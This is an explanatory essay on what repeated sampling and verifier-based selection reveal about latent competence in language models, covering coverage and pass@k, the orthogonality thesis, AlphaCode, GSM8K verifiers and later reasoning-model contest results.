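# What repeated-sampling results show about hidden competence in language models

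## The argument from repeated sampling to hidden competence

Repeated sampling means running a language model many times on the same problem and keeping an output that passes some check. The model generates text partly at random, so each run can turn out differently. The share of problems it solves at least once keeps growing with the number of runs, often across several orders of magnitude. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the openly available model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. It resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts per issue.

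The model did not change between the first attempt and the 250th. Some people take results like this as evidence that the model already had the ability but rarely showed it, and that whoever supplies the check can direct that ability at any objective. Others answer that a model will produce rare outputs of all kinds if given enough samples, so finding one is not evidence of an ability. The disagreement is related to the older question in AI theory of whether an agent's capability and its aims are independent.

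### How a language model produces a sample

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end, and the complete output is one sample.

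A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

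Repeated sampling relies on deliberate random draws. Two samples for the same prompt differ because their draws differ, and the differences compound. If one run draws "all" and another draws "the", every later probability depends on a different text. In a long mathematical solution, one early draw can commit the rest to a method that fails. Outputs can also vary unintentionally at temperature zero, even though the program always takes the most probable token and should in theory produce the same output every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together, which alter the order in which the server adds rounded numbers.

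A model's sampling distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs for a prompt. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, since the probabilities of its tokens multiply, but success on a problem depends on the combined probability of all the outputs that would count as correct. This total is the single-sample success rate, written p.

### Coverage, precision and the verifier

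Suppose a model produces 1,000 samples for a programming problem and 3 of them are correct. The estimate of p is then 0.003, and someone who asks the model once will almost certainly get a wrong program. The chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. For p = 0.003 that comes to about 26% with 100 samples and 95% with 1,000. Averaged over a set of problems, this quantity is coverage, also known as pass@k: the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. (Nobody knows p exactly, so experimenters work from the count. Of all the ways to pick 100 samples out of those 1,000, about 27% include a correct one, and Brown and colleagues use that kind of proportion as their estimate.)

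Even when a pool contains correct samples, as with the 3 good programs among 997 bad ones, a verifier must pick them out. The verifier can be anything that judges samples, such as unit tests, a proof checker, an answer key or a trained scoring model. Precision is how often the selected sample is correct. A verifier that never errs selects a correct sample whenever the pool contains one. Picking at random from the example's pool succeeds only 3 times in 1,000, even though the problem counts as covered. For formal proofs and code, an automatic check can identify the correct samples. For mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues computed coverage with the answer key, which a user with a new problem would not have.

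### Goals and intelligence as separate parts

The other half of the argument comes from philosophy. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that such combinations are logically possible, not that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they wanted.

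Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims that for each tractable goal, there is at least one possible intelligent agent that pursues it. Particular architectures may still suit some goals better than others. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object to how the thesis is used in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. In their view, the argument's premise about superintelligence requires general intelligence, while its premise about orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, so the two premises can't be combined to support the conclusion. Repeated sampling measures success at set tasks, which is closer to instrumental intelligence.

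Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This is trivial for a program that chooses actions by maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, because its builder can replace the function and leave the planning machinery alone. Neural networks have no separate utility function to replace, so Armstrong needs a different argument. He imagines attaching an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions, to a human-level AI with some goal G. The AI asks the Oracle what each option would lead to and takes the option that best serves G, so the pair amounts to a superintelligent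 agent with goal G. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis would have to hold that nobody could ever build the Oracle.

The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the same division as an engineering design in which a world model predicts consequences, a reward function ranks them, and a planner searches for the best plan. In this design, a builder can swap any part without changing the others. The essay also distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished system can switch goals while it operates. Bostrom's thesis concerns orthogonality in design. The sampling argument concerns something closer to orthogonality at runtime, since it takes an existing model and changes only the check.

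*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts systems that score options against an objective as they run with systems that have learned a mapping from inputs to solutions. A single sample from a language model comes from a learned mapping, so the model on its own does not look like a planner with a replaceable objective. With a verifier and a budget of 1,000 samples, the combined system does search and score options. It resembles Armstrong's pair, with the model in the Oracle's place, except that his Oracle answers accurately and the model may be wrong 997 times in 1,000.

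### The argument in steps

Joined together, the sampling results and the picture of separable parts yield this argument:

1. When a model produces many samples for a hard problem, some of them are correct.
2. The verifier, and not the model, determines which samples survive.
3. The competence behind the correct samples is therefore present in the model, whatever the model's default goals.
4. Competence and goals can therefore come apart, and a different verifier would put the same competence to a different use.

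Step 1 can be checked by measurement, and it holds in many cases but not all. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. AlphaCode, an earlier system built for such competitions, was still improving at a million samples per problem. But every model in the Pythia family scored zero on the same problems as Gemma-2B, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Step 2 describes how the apparatus works, and the dispute is over the two inferences introduced by "therefore".

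The term "default goals" in step 3 needs care, because the sampling results can be explained without assuming that a language model wants anything. Armstrong offers a minimal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A chat assistant that steers many kinds of prompts towards a helpful reply would pass. A base model, trained only to predict text, steers much less and continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. "Default behaviour" is a more modest term that fits both, meaning what the model tends to produce when nothing selects among its samples. Step 3 then becomes the claim that the competence is present even where the sampling distribution puts most of its probability on something else.

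A low p can have more than one cause. A model may fail at a proof because it is bad at proofs, or refuse to write an insult because its training made refusals likely. We can't tell these cases apart by counting successes, but only the refusal is related to goals.

### Latent competence, or rare outputs within reach

On one reading, the correct samples reveal latent competence, an ability that the model has but seldom shows by default. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopt this reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they count a problem as within the model's "potential scope" if any of k samples solves it. They grant that uniformly random tokens would also produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 samples. The size of the gap gives this reply some force. With a vocabulary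 of 50,000 tokens, uniform random choice would produce one particular 100-token program about once in 10<sup>470</sup> tries. A model that writes a working program once in 1,000 tries has done nearly all of the narrowing down before the verifier checks any samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states that selection by a verifier can recover only capability that the model's proposals already expose.

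The rival reading is that the curves show only that a large enough sampling budget can produce rare outputs. Brown and colleagues point out that any model which gives every sequence a non-zero probability would achieve perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage in the limit therefore cannot distinguish a good model from a poor one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Beyond Pass@k* about questions with short numerical answers. One of their test sets had only 30 possible answers, and the base model reached full coverage on it with 8,192 samples. They conclude that pass@k at large k mixes capability with chance. The same reasoning applies to behaviour that isn't a skill. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that behaviour too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand queries can still appear when a model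 handles billions.

The Pythia results are consistent with both hidden competence and guessing. The very small Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000, but no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training, in which case the contrast would reflect what the models had learned. But the mathematics problems required only a matching final answer, while the programs had to pass tests, so guessing could produce much of the same contrast.

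Zero successes on a problem are also hard to interpret. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models coverage as rising towards a ceiling set by the problems that a model never solves, however many samples it draws. But a finite number of samples can't establish which problems those are. If a model fails a problem in all 10,000 samples, its probability of success per sample could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* therefore attributes a levelling curve to a mixture of problems the model can't solve and problems it can solve but has missed by chance.

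### Latent is not the same as objective-neutral

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Step 3 requires the competence to be latent, while Step 4 also requires it to be objective-neutral, meaning equally available for any objective of similar difficulty, whatever the model was trained to favour.

Competence and neutrality between objectives can each occur without the other. The title *Large Language Monkeys* alludes to the thought experiment of a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and, given unlimited time, types any given text. The monkey is neutral between objectives, since any two texts of equal length are equally likely, but it has no competence. A model, by contrast, might write a working program once in 1,000 tries when its training encouraged what the program does, and only once in a billion tries for an equally simple program that does something its training discouraged. That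 model could have real, latent competence at the first task while being far from neutral between the two.

Changing the verifier changes which samples are kept, but not the sampling distribution that training produced. The GitHub experiment could not detect a bias of this kind because the model was prompted for a repair and the verifier selected for one, so the model's default behaviour matched the objective throughout.

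### Observations that would separate the readings

Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's samples are correct. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never the rest both score 50% with a single sample. At τ = 0.8, however, the first model's score falls to zero and the second's stays at 50%. If a base model's Cover@τ falls to zero even at a very low τ, the model looks more like it is guessing. Someone who believes in latent competence can reply that such competence shows only rarely by definition, so the threshold is more informative when compared with the success rate that guessing alone would produce.

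A rare correct answer suggests ability if the reasoning before it is valid and luck if the reasoning is nonsense, so Yue and colleagues read samples by hand. Another check is to change the problem's numbers or wording. If a model solves the original 3 times in 1,000 because it has the ability, it should solve the variants at about the same rate. It would not do so if its successes came from an accident of phrasing.

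Further training also provides evidence, especially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. If rare successes draw on a real ability, rewarding them should make success common on new problems of the same kind. If they are flukes, the reward has little to strengthen. Both single-sample success and coverage over many samples must be measured, because they can move in opposite directions, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models beat their base models at small k and lost to them at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 samples after a teacher supplied guidance on problems near or beyond the edge of the base model's coverage. A loss of coverage at large k is a loss of ability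 if rare successes draw on a real ability, but may be only a loss of lucky hits if they don't.

None of these tests provides evidence about neutrality. To test that, an experimenter would have to choose equally difficult objectives, some in line with the model's training and some against it, give each its own equally reliable verifier, and compare the single-sample success rates.

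## How sample-and-filter systems work: AlphaCode and the math verifiers

Two early systems relied on repeated sampling: AlphaCode, which wrote programs for contest problems, and an OpenAI system that solved school mathematics problems. Their builders put the objective into the training data, the training method and the prompt as well as the verifier, so the samples were already more likely to be correct before a verifier checked them. Step 2 of the argument, that the verifier rather than the model determines which samples survive, is therefore only partly true of these systems.

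### A contest problem

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) puts the system at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a website that hosts timed programming contests.

"Backspace", a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, gives two strings of letters, s and t. The contestant must write a program that decides whether someone typing s from left to right can produce t by pressing backspace in place of any of the letters. Each backspace deletes the last letter still there. For s = "ababa" and t = "ba", pressing backspace in place of the first and fourth letters works. The problem statement includes a few such examples with their answers, known as example tests. Codeforces then runs each submitted program on hidden tests, which are longer and cover unusual cases, with a time limit of two seconds.

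Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, report most of their results as 10@k, the share of problems for which at least one of up to ten submissions, chosen from k samples, passes the hidden tests. Coverage is the upper limit on 10@k. The two are equal only if the submissions include a correct sample whenever the pool contains one.

### From GitHub to ten submissions

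Li and colleagues first trained models to predict 715 gigabytes of public GitHub code in twelve programming languages. The models came in five sizes, from about 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At this stage they learned what code people write, good or bad, and were not yet trained to solve contest problems. This training alone made nearly all strings of characters very improbable as outputs.

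AlphaCode gets its objective from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. That set, CodeContests, contained 13,328 training problems and the programs people had submitted for them, with an average of 493 submissions per problem in C++, 281 in Python and 148 in Java. Many were wrong, and only 27% of the C++ submissions were correct. Li and colleagues kept the wrong ones and added a few lines above each problem description, one of which stated whether the submission was correct. When AlphaCode worked on a new problem, this line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION". Presumably the same model could also have produced typical failures if asked for an incorrect solution, so the label selects between two objectives. It can do so only because the training data contained both correct and incorrect programs, labelled as such.

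AlphaCode's training also took into account that a contestant needs only one working solution. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data, so Li and colleagues used a variant of GOLD, a reinforcement learning method that works from a fixed set of examples. With GOLD, the model learns from tokens to which it already assigns a high probability and ignores those to which it assigns a very low one. The researchers compare ordinary training to recall and GOLD to precision. They use "precision" loosely to mean that the model concentrates its probability on fewer solutions instead of covering them all, rather than how often the selected sample is correct.

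AlphaCode then drew up to a million samples per problem. It wrote half of them in Python and half in C++, and each prompt included random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", and a random difficulty rating. The pool therefore mixes samples from many distributions, one for each version of the prompt, and p for a problem is an average over them. The tags affected the results on one problem about prime numbers, where Li and colleagues drew 2,048 samples with each of two tags and got 9 correct programs with "brute force" and 29 with "number theory".

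Next, the system ran every program on the example tests and threw out the roughly 99% that failed. With a million samples from the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.73% passed, and for about 8% of the problems none did. This filter is the verifier that the argument refers to. It works without any knowledge of the model, and the example tests could easily be replaced with others.

The filter can still leave thousands of programs for ten submissions, and many of them do the same thing with different code. So Li and colleagues trained another model to generate test inputs, ran the remaining programs on them and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This works without knowing the right outputs because correct programs tend to agree with one another, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. But because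 larger groups go first, the selection depends partly on which programs the model tends to write, and a correct program whose behaviour is rare among those that pass the example tests may not be submitted.

The objective enters most obviously through the problem description, and Li and colleagues tested its effect by rewording a few problems. With the original wording, 17.1% of samples from their 1-billion-parameter model were correct. A more verbose description made little difference (19.4%), but one that asked for the opposite of the original task cut the share to 0.1%. In AlphaCode, changing only the verifier is therefore a poor substitute for changing the request. A verifier for the original task could still have found a solution among those samples, but it would have needed about 1,000 on average instead of about six.

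### What a million samples bought

With clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 21.0% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples each, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. These problems all appeared after the training data ended. There were only 117, so 34.2% is 40 problems. Li and colleagues had also tuned some of their settings on this set. On a separate test set of 165 problems, the same system solved 16.4% with 1,000 samples and 29.6% with 100,000.

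The solve rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples solves a similar number of additional problems. With only ten submissions, the line bends down slightly at the largest sample counts. Larger models have steeper lines. Without clustering, the models with 9 billion and 41 billion parameters both solved 16.9% of validation problems with 1,000 samples, but with a million samples the larger model solved 31.8% and the smaller one 30.1%. That is a gap of two problems, though the larger model was also ahead at every sample count on the test set. Li and colleagues point out that a steeper line means the better model needs exponentially fewer samples to reach a given solve rate.

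More samples help only if there is a way to select among them. When Li and colleagues submitted ten samples at random, without the filter, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples they drew. With filtering and clustering, it rose but remained well below coverage. They also ran a combination of the two largest models in simulations of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. With at most ten submissions per problem, it would have finished in the top 54.3% on average. Without that limit, it would have finished in the top 48.8%, because some correct programs were in the pool but ranked too low to be among the first ten submissions. It needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved without the limit, compared with 2.4 with it.

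Li and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying solutions from its training data. They searched for the longest passages that 50 correct C++ programs and 50 correct Python programs shared with that data. These passages were mostly routine code for reading input, and human solutions overlapped with the data at similar rates.

### What the correctness signal changed

To see what each part of the system contributed, Li and colleagues started from a plain 1-billion-parameter model and added one component at a time. These are the later steps, as 10@k on the validation set, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

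| Samples per problem | Without the correctness signal | Correctness signal added | GOLD added | Clustering added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% (6.4–7.0) | 10.6% (9.8–11.1) | 12.4% (12.0–13.0) | 12.2% (10.8–13.4) |
| 10,000 | 13.7% (12.8–14.9) | 16.6% (16.4–16.9) | 17.3% (16.9–17.6) | 18.0% (17.3–18.8) |
| 100,000 | 19.3% (18.1–20.0) | 20.2% (19.6–20.7) | 21.5% (20.5–22.2) | 24.1% (23.2–25.0) |
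| 1 million | 22.4% (21.3–23.0) | 23.2% (21.7–23.9) | 24.2% (23.1–24.4) | 28.4% (27.5–29.3) |

With 1,000 samples, the correctness signal raised the solve rate by more than half, from 6.8% to 10.6%, and the intervals are far apart. With a million samples, it added only 0.8 points and the intervals mostly overlap, so the true effect there could be zero. This may mean that the signal mainly made correct programs more common among the samples, and that a model without it could solve nearly as many problems by drawing more. Interpolating between the first two rows gives an estimate of about 3,500 samples for the model without the signal to match the other's solve rate at 1,000.

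If that is right, it gives the argument from repeated sampling some support. Training had made the model more likely to write correct programs by default, and drawing enough samples nearly matched that performance without this advantage. But a factor of 3.5 is small, so the result is weak evidence about an objective that training has made a thousand or a million times less likely.

There are also reasons to doubt this reading. The intervals account for variation from sampling and from retraining the model, but not from the choice of the 117 problems, and 0.8 points is about one problem. The experiment also did not separate the signal's two parts, the label in the prompt and a side task during training in which the model judged whether a submission was correct. The most serious doubt is that 10@k depends on selection as well as coverage. At a million samples, selection seems to have been the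 bottleneck, since clustering raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% without adding any samples. The signal might have helped the model produce correct samples for more problems without those samples being among the ten submitted. Measuring coverage with and without the signal would settle this, but the comparison does not include it.

### Where the competence came from

Another comparison varied the pre-training and kept the fine-tuning the same. Without any pre-training, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples, 7.0% with 10,000 and 10.5% with 100,000. With pre-training on all of the GitHub data, it solved 12.4%, 17.3% and 21.5%. The model trained only on contest data therefore solved fewer problems with 100,000 samples than the pre-trained model did with 1,000. This suggests that a good part of what the samples draw on came from ordinary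 code that had nothing to do with contests. A model pre-trained on a general collection of text, which included some GitHub code, did almost as well, solving 21.2% with 100,000 samples.

Pre-training alone was not enough either. While checking that no solutions had leaked into the training data, Li and colleagues drew about 13,000 samples per problem from a model trained on GitHub code but no contest data, and it solved none of the validation problems. The ability may already have been there, and fine-tuning may have made it common enough to see. It is just as possible that the model learned to solve contest problems from the millions of correct programs in the fine-tuning data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a verifier attached to the GitHub model would have had no correct samples to select.

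### A verifier that has to learn

Unlike programming contest problems, math word problems don't come with tests, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to check solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They first hired people to write 8,500 grade-school problems with worked solutions, a collection they called GSM8K. A typical problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One asks how much food a kennel needs for a week, given the number of dogs of two breeds and how much a dog of each breed eats per day.

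The training had three stages:

1. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3 family on 7,500 of the problems and their solutions, for two epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) This model is the generator.
2. They drew 100 samples from the generator for each training problem and marked a sample as correct if its final answer matched the known one.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked samples. It reads a problem and a solution and estimates, after every token, the probability that the solution is correct.

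To answer a new problem, the system uses best-of-N with N = 100: it draws 100 samples from the generator and returns the one the verifier scores highest.

The marks in stage 2 depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is marked correct, and the verifier trains on that error. It also learns from a single generator's output. Using the same generator for a different objective would require new marks and a new round of verifier training, whereas a filter that runs tests would need only a new test file.

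For comparison, Cobbe and colleagues had models that were only fine-tuned produce one solution per problem at temperature zero. On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain they equate to making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI reported that its system solved 55% of the problems on a test where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it memorised the answers to the training problems before it could learn to recognise sound reasoning.

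"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the paper suggests that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues. This fits the view that most of the competence was in the generator and that the verifier had the easier job of picking out correct solutions.

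With the 6-billion-parameter models, performance using the verifier improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. A larger pool contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that score very highly, and the system returns whichever solution scores best. Cobbe and colleagues improved the results by taking a vote among the final answers of several top-ranked solutions. With 100 samples, it was best to include the top three to five solutions in the vote, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. AlphaCode's clustering similarly uses agreement among samples.

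### Better on one try, worse on a hundred

Another of their experiments compared the model's default behaviour with what a verifier could find among its samples. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter generator for 100 epochs and tracked how many test problems it solved with one sample at temperature zero and how many it solved at least once in 100 samples at temperature 0.7. The single-sample figure rose almost throughout, but the 100-sample figure peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

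Cobbe and colleagues explain this by overconfidence. As the model trains repeatedly on the same solutions, it puts more probability on a few ways of answering. This helps when it gets one attempt, but with a hundred attempts, many of the samples repeat the same approach and all fail if that approach is wrong. They therefore stopped training their generators after two epochs, when the single-sample success rate was still well below its peak. Yue and colleagues later reported a similar tradeoff for RLVR.

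So the competence that a verifier can reach depends on how training changes the model's default behaviour. In this experiment, training on a single objective improved the default answer but also made some correct solutions too rare to appear in 100 samples.

AlphaCode behaved differently. In an early run, the 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse at predicting held-out solutions after about 50,000 training steps, which normally indicates overfitting, but its solve rate with 1,024 samples and ten submissions kept rising. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones. The results may differ because CodeContests has hundreds of submissions per problem, which makes a model less likely to settle on a single solution. Neither group tested that explanation.

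### From mass sampling to reasoning models

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, and their successors divide the work differently between model and verifier. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor built on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model. It kept AlphaCode's stages, generating up to a million samples per problem, filtering out about 95% of them and clustering the remaining programs by behavior. It added a second Gemini model that scored the programs and picked the most promising one from each of the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from recent Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for the original. With about 100 samples per problem, it matched AlphaCode's performance with a million.

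AlphaCode 2 needed 10,000 times fewer samples than AlphaCode. Better selection alone could explain very little of that reduction, since no selection method can find a program that isn't among the 100 sampled. Most of it must come from a better sampling distribution. The reduction does not show that the ability was latent in AlphaCode, because AlphaCode 2 was a different, stronger model trained on more and better data.

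Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of these models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. The problems are worth 600 points in total, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

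For the first system, o1-ioi, OpenAI built a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The system drew 10,000 samples for every subtask, clustered them by their outputs on test inputs the model had written, ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function and other checks, and submitted the best. In the live contest it earned 213 points, around the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the system would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The hand-built procedure therefore gained 57 of the roughly 206 points between 50 random submissions per problem and 10,000.

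OpenAI later ran a stronger model, o3, on the same problems without this procedure, and it scored 395.64. OpenAI still did some selection, drawing 1,024 samples per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, but nobody had to divide the problems into subtasks or design a ranking. On Codeforces, where ratings work much like those in chess, o1-ioi rated 1807 on its own, 2092 with a filter on the public tests and 2214 with the full procedure, while o3 rated 2724.

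Since o3 also had more training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of hand-built selection, and OpenAI did not report results for o3 with the old procedure. The comparison does show that a better model can improve results more than adding an elaborate selection procedure to a weaker one. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, ran both on small cases and compared the outputs. It was checking its answer within a single sample, and OpenAI reports that this habit emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. Such a model does part of the selection in step 2 by default, and it selects for the objective that training rewarded.

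Mass sampling remained in use for a time. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined it with behavioural clustering to bring gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human contestant in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that two of those problems were solved by none of the 12 human finalists, and that OpenAI also won the other division. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system was a model with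 a small amount of software that let it use more computation during the contest. One of the hardest problems took it about three hours and several failed attempts.

A month later, an NVIDIA system outscored the best human at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran live during the contest and scored 535.4 points. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system's method partly resembled AlphaCode's. In each of the first four rounds, it generated 200 programs per problem, grouped similar ones and submitted ten. In the fifth, it generated 1,000. The main novelty was that the scores from each round went into the prompt for the next, so verification changed the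 sampling distribution as well as sorting the samples.

Ficek and colleagues also report a smaller model's scores on the 2025 problems before and after further training. Before that training, the model averaged 130 points with one sample per problem and 272 with 200, counting the best result on each subtask as a perfect verifier would. Afterwards it averaged 291 with one sample, more than it had previously scored with perfect selection from 200. However, much of the training used 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, so the added competence may not have been latent in the smaller one.

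## Why coverage rises with the number of samples

AlphaCode solved a similar number of additional contest problems with each tenfold increase in samples, and coverage rises just as steadily for many other models and tasks. The steady rise comes from the mix of problems in a benchmark, some of which the model solves often and some almost never, rather than from hidden competence gradually emerging. Problems the model could never solve can go unnoticed for a long time while the curve is still rising.

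### Estimating coverage from a finite pool

To measure coverage, an experimenter draws N samples for each problem and counts the correct ones. If there are M problems and problem i has C<sub>i</sub> correct samples, the estimate for any k up to N is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

The upper binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose k samples from the incorrect ones, and the lower one counts the ways to choose k from all N. Dividing the upper by the lower gives the fraction of selections that contain no correct sample. Brown and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on models that write code.

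A more obvious method is to estimate p as C/N and put that into $1-(1-p)^k$, but the result tends to be too low. Suppose 1 of 10 samples is correct and k is 5. The obvious method gives $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. The formula gives 50%, because half of all possible sets of five samples include the correct one. The formula is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment, because any 5 of the 10 samples are themselves a fair draw of 5. The obvious method is biased because underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

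An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. A problem with exactly one correct sample out of N contributes k/N to the sum. With 10,000 samples, it counts as 1% solved at k = 100, 10% solved at k = 1,000 and fully solved at k = 10,000. If its true p is 1 in 10,000, another 10,000 samples would include no correct one 37% of the time. Coverage estimates at large k depend heavily on problems like this.

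### Ten thousand samples on five tasks

The most widely cited coverage curves come from Brown and colleagues, who used five tasks:

| Task | Problems | What counts as solved | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | Final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 harder word problems | Final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 problems stated in Lean 4, a formal proof language | The proof checker accepts the proof | 10,000 |
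| CodeContests | Programming contest problems, answered in Python | The program passes hidden tests | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real GitHub issues that need changes to one file | The project's own tests pass | 250 |

All the samples for a problem came from the same prompt and settings, and none depended on an earlier one. On SWE-bench Lite, one sample is a whole session in which the model explores and edits a code base with software tools, so the researchers stopped at 250 samples per problem to limit the cost.

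Coverage rose smoothly with the number of samples on all five tasks. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, went from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, solving all but two of the 128 problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct reached 56% on SWE-bench Lite with repeated sampling, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model on every task they were tested on, but with enough samples all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

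Several samples from a weaker model could also be cheaper than one from a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct the same amount of computation, the smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

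Coverage also rose for the other models they tried, apart from the Pythia family's zeros on CodeContests.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes many of these curves:

$$c \approx \exp(ak^{b})$$

Here c is coverage, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises with k. With one sample (k = 1), coverage is e<sup>a</sup>. As k grows, k<sup>b</sup> shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. The negative logarithm of coverage shrinks by the same proportion every time k doubles.

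Fitting the formula to two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9% coverage at one attempt and 56% at 250, gives b of about −0.21. The fitted curve predicts 27% at five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. It would reach 90% at about 870,000 attempts per issue.

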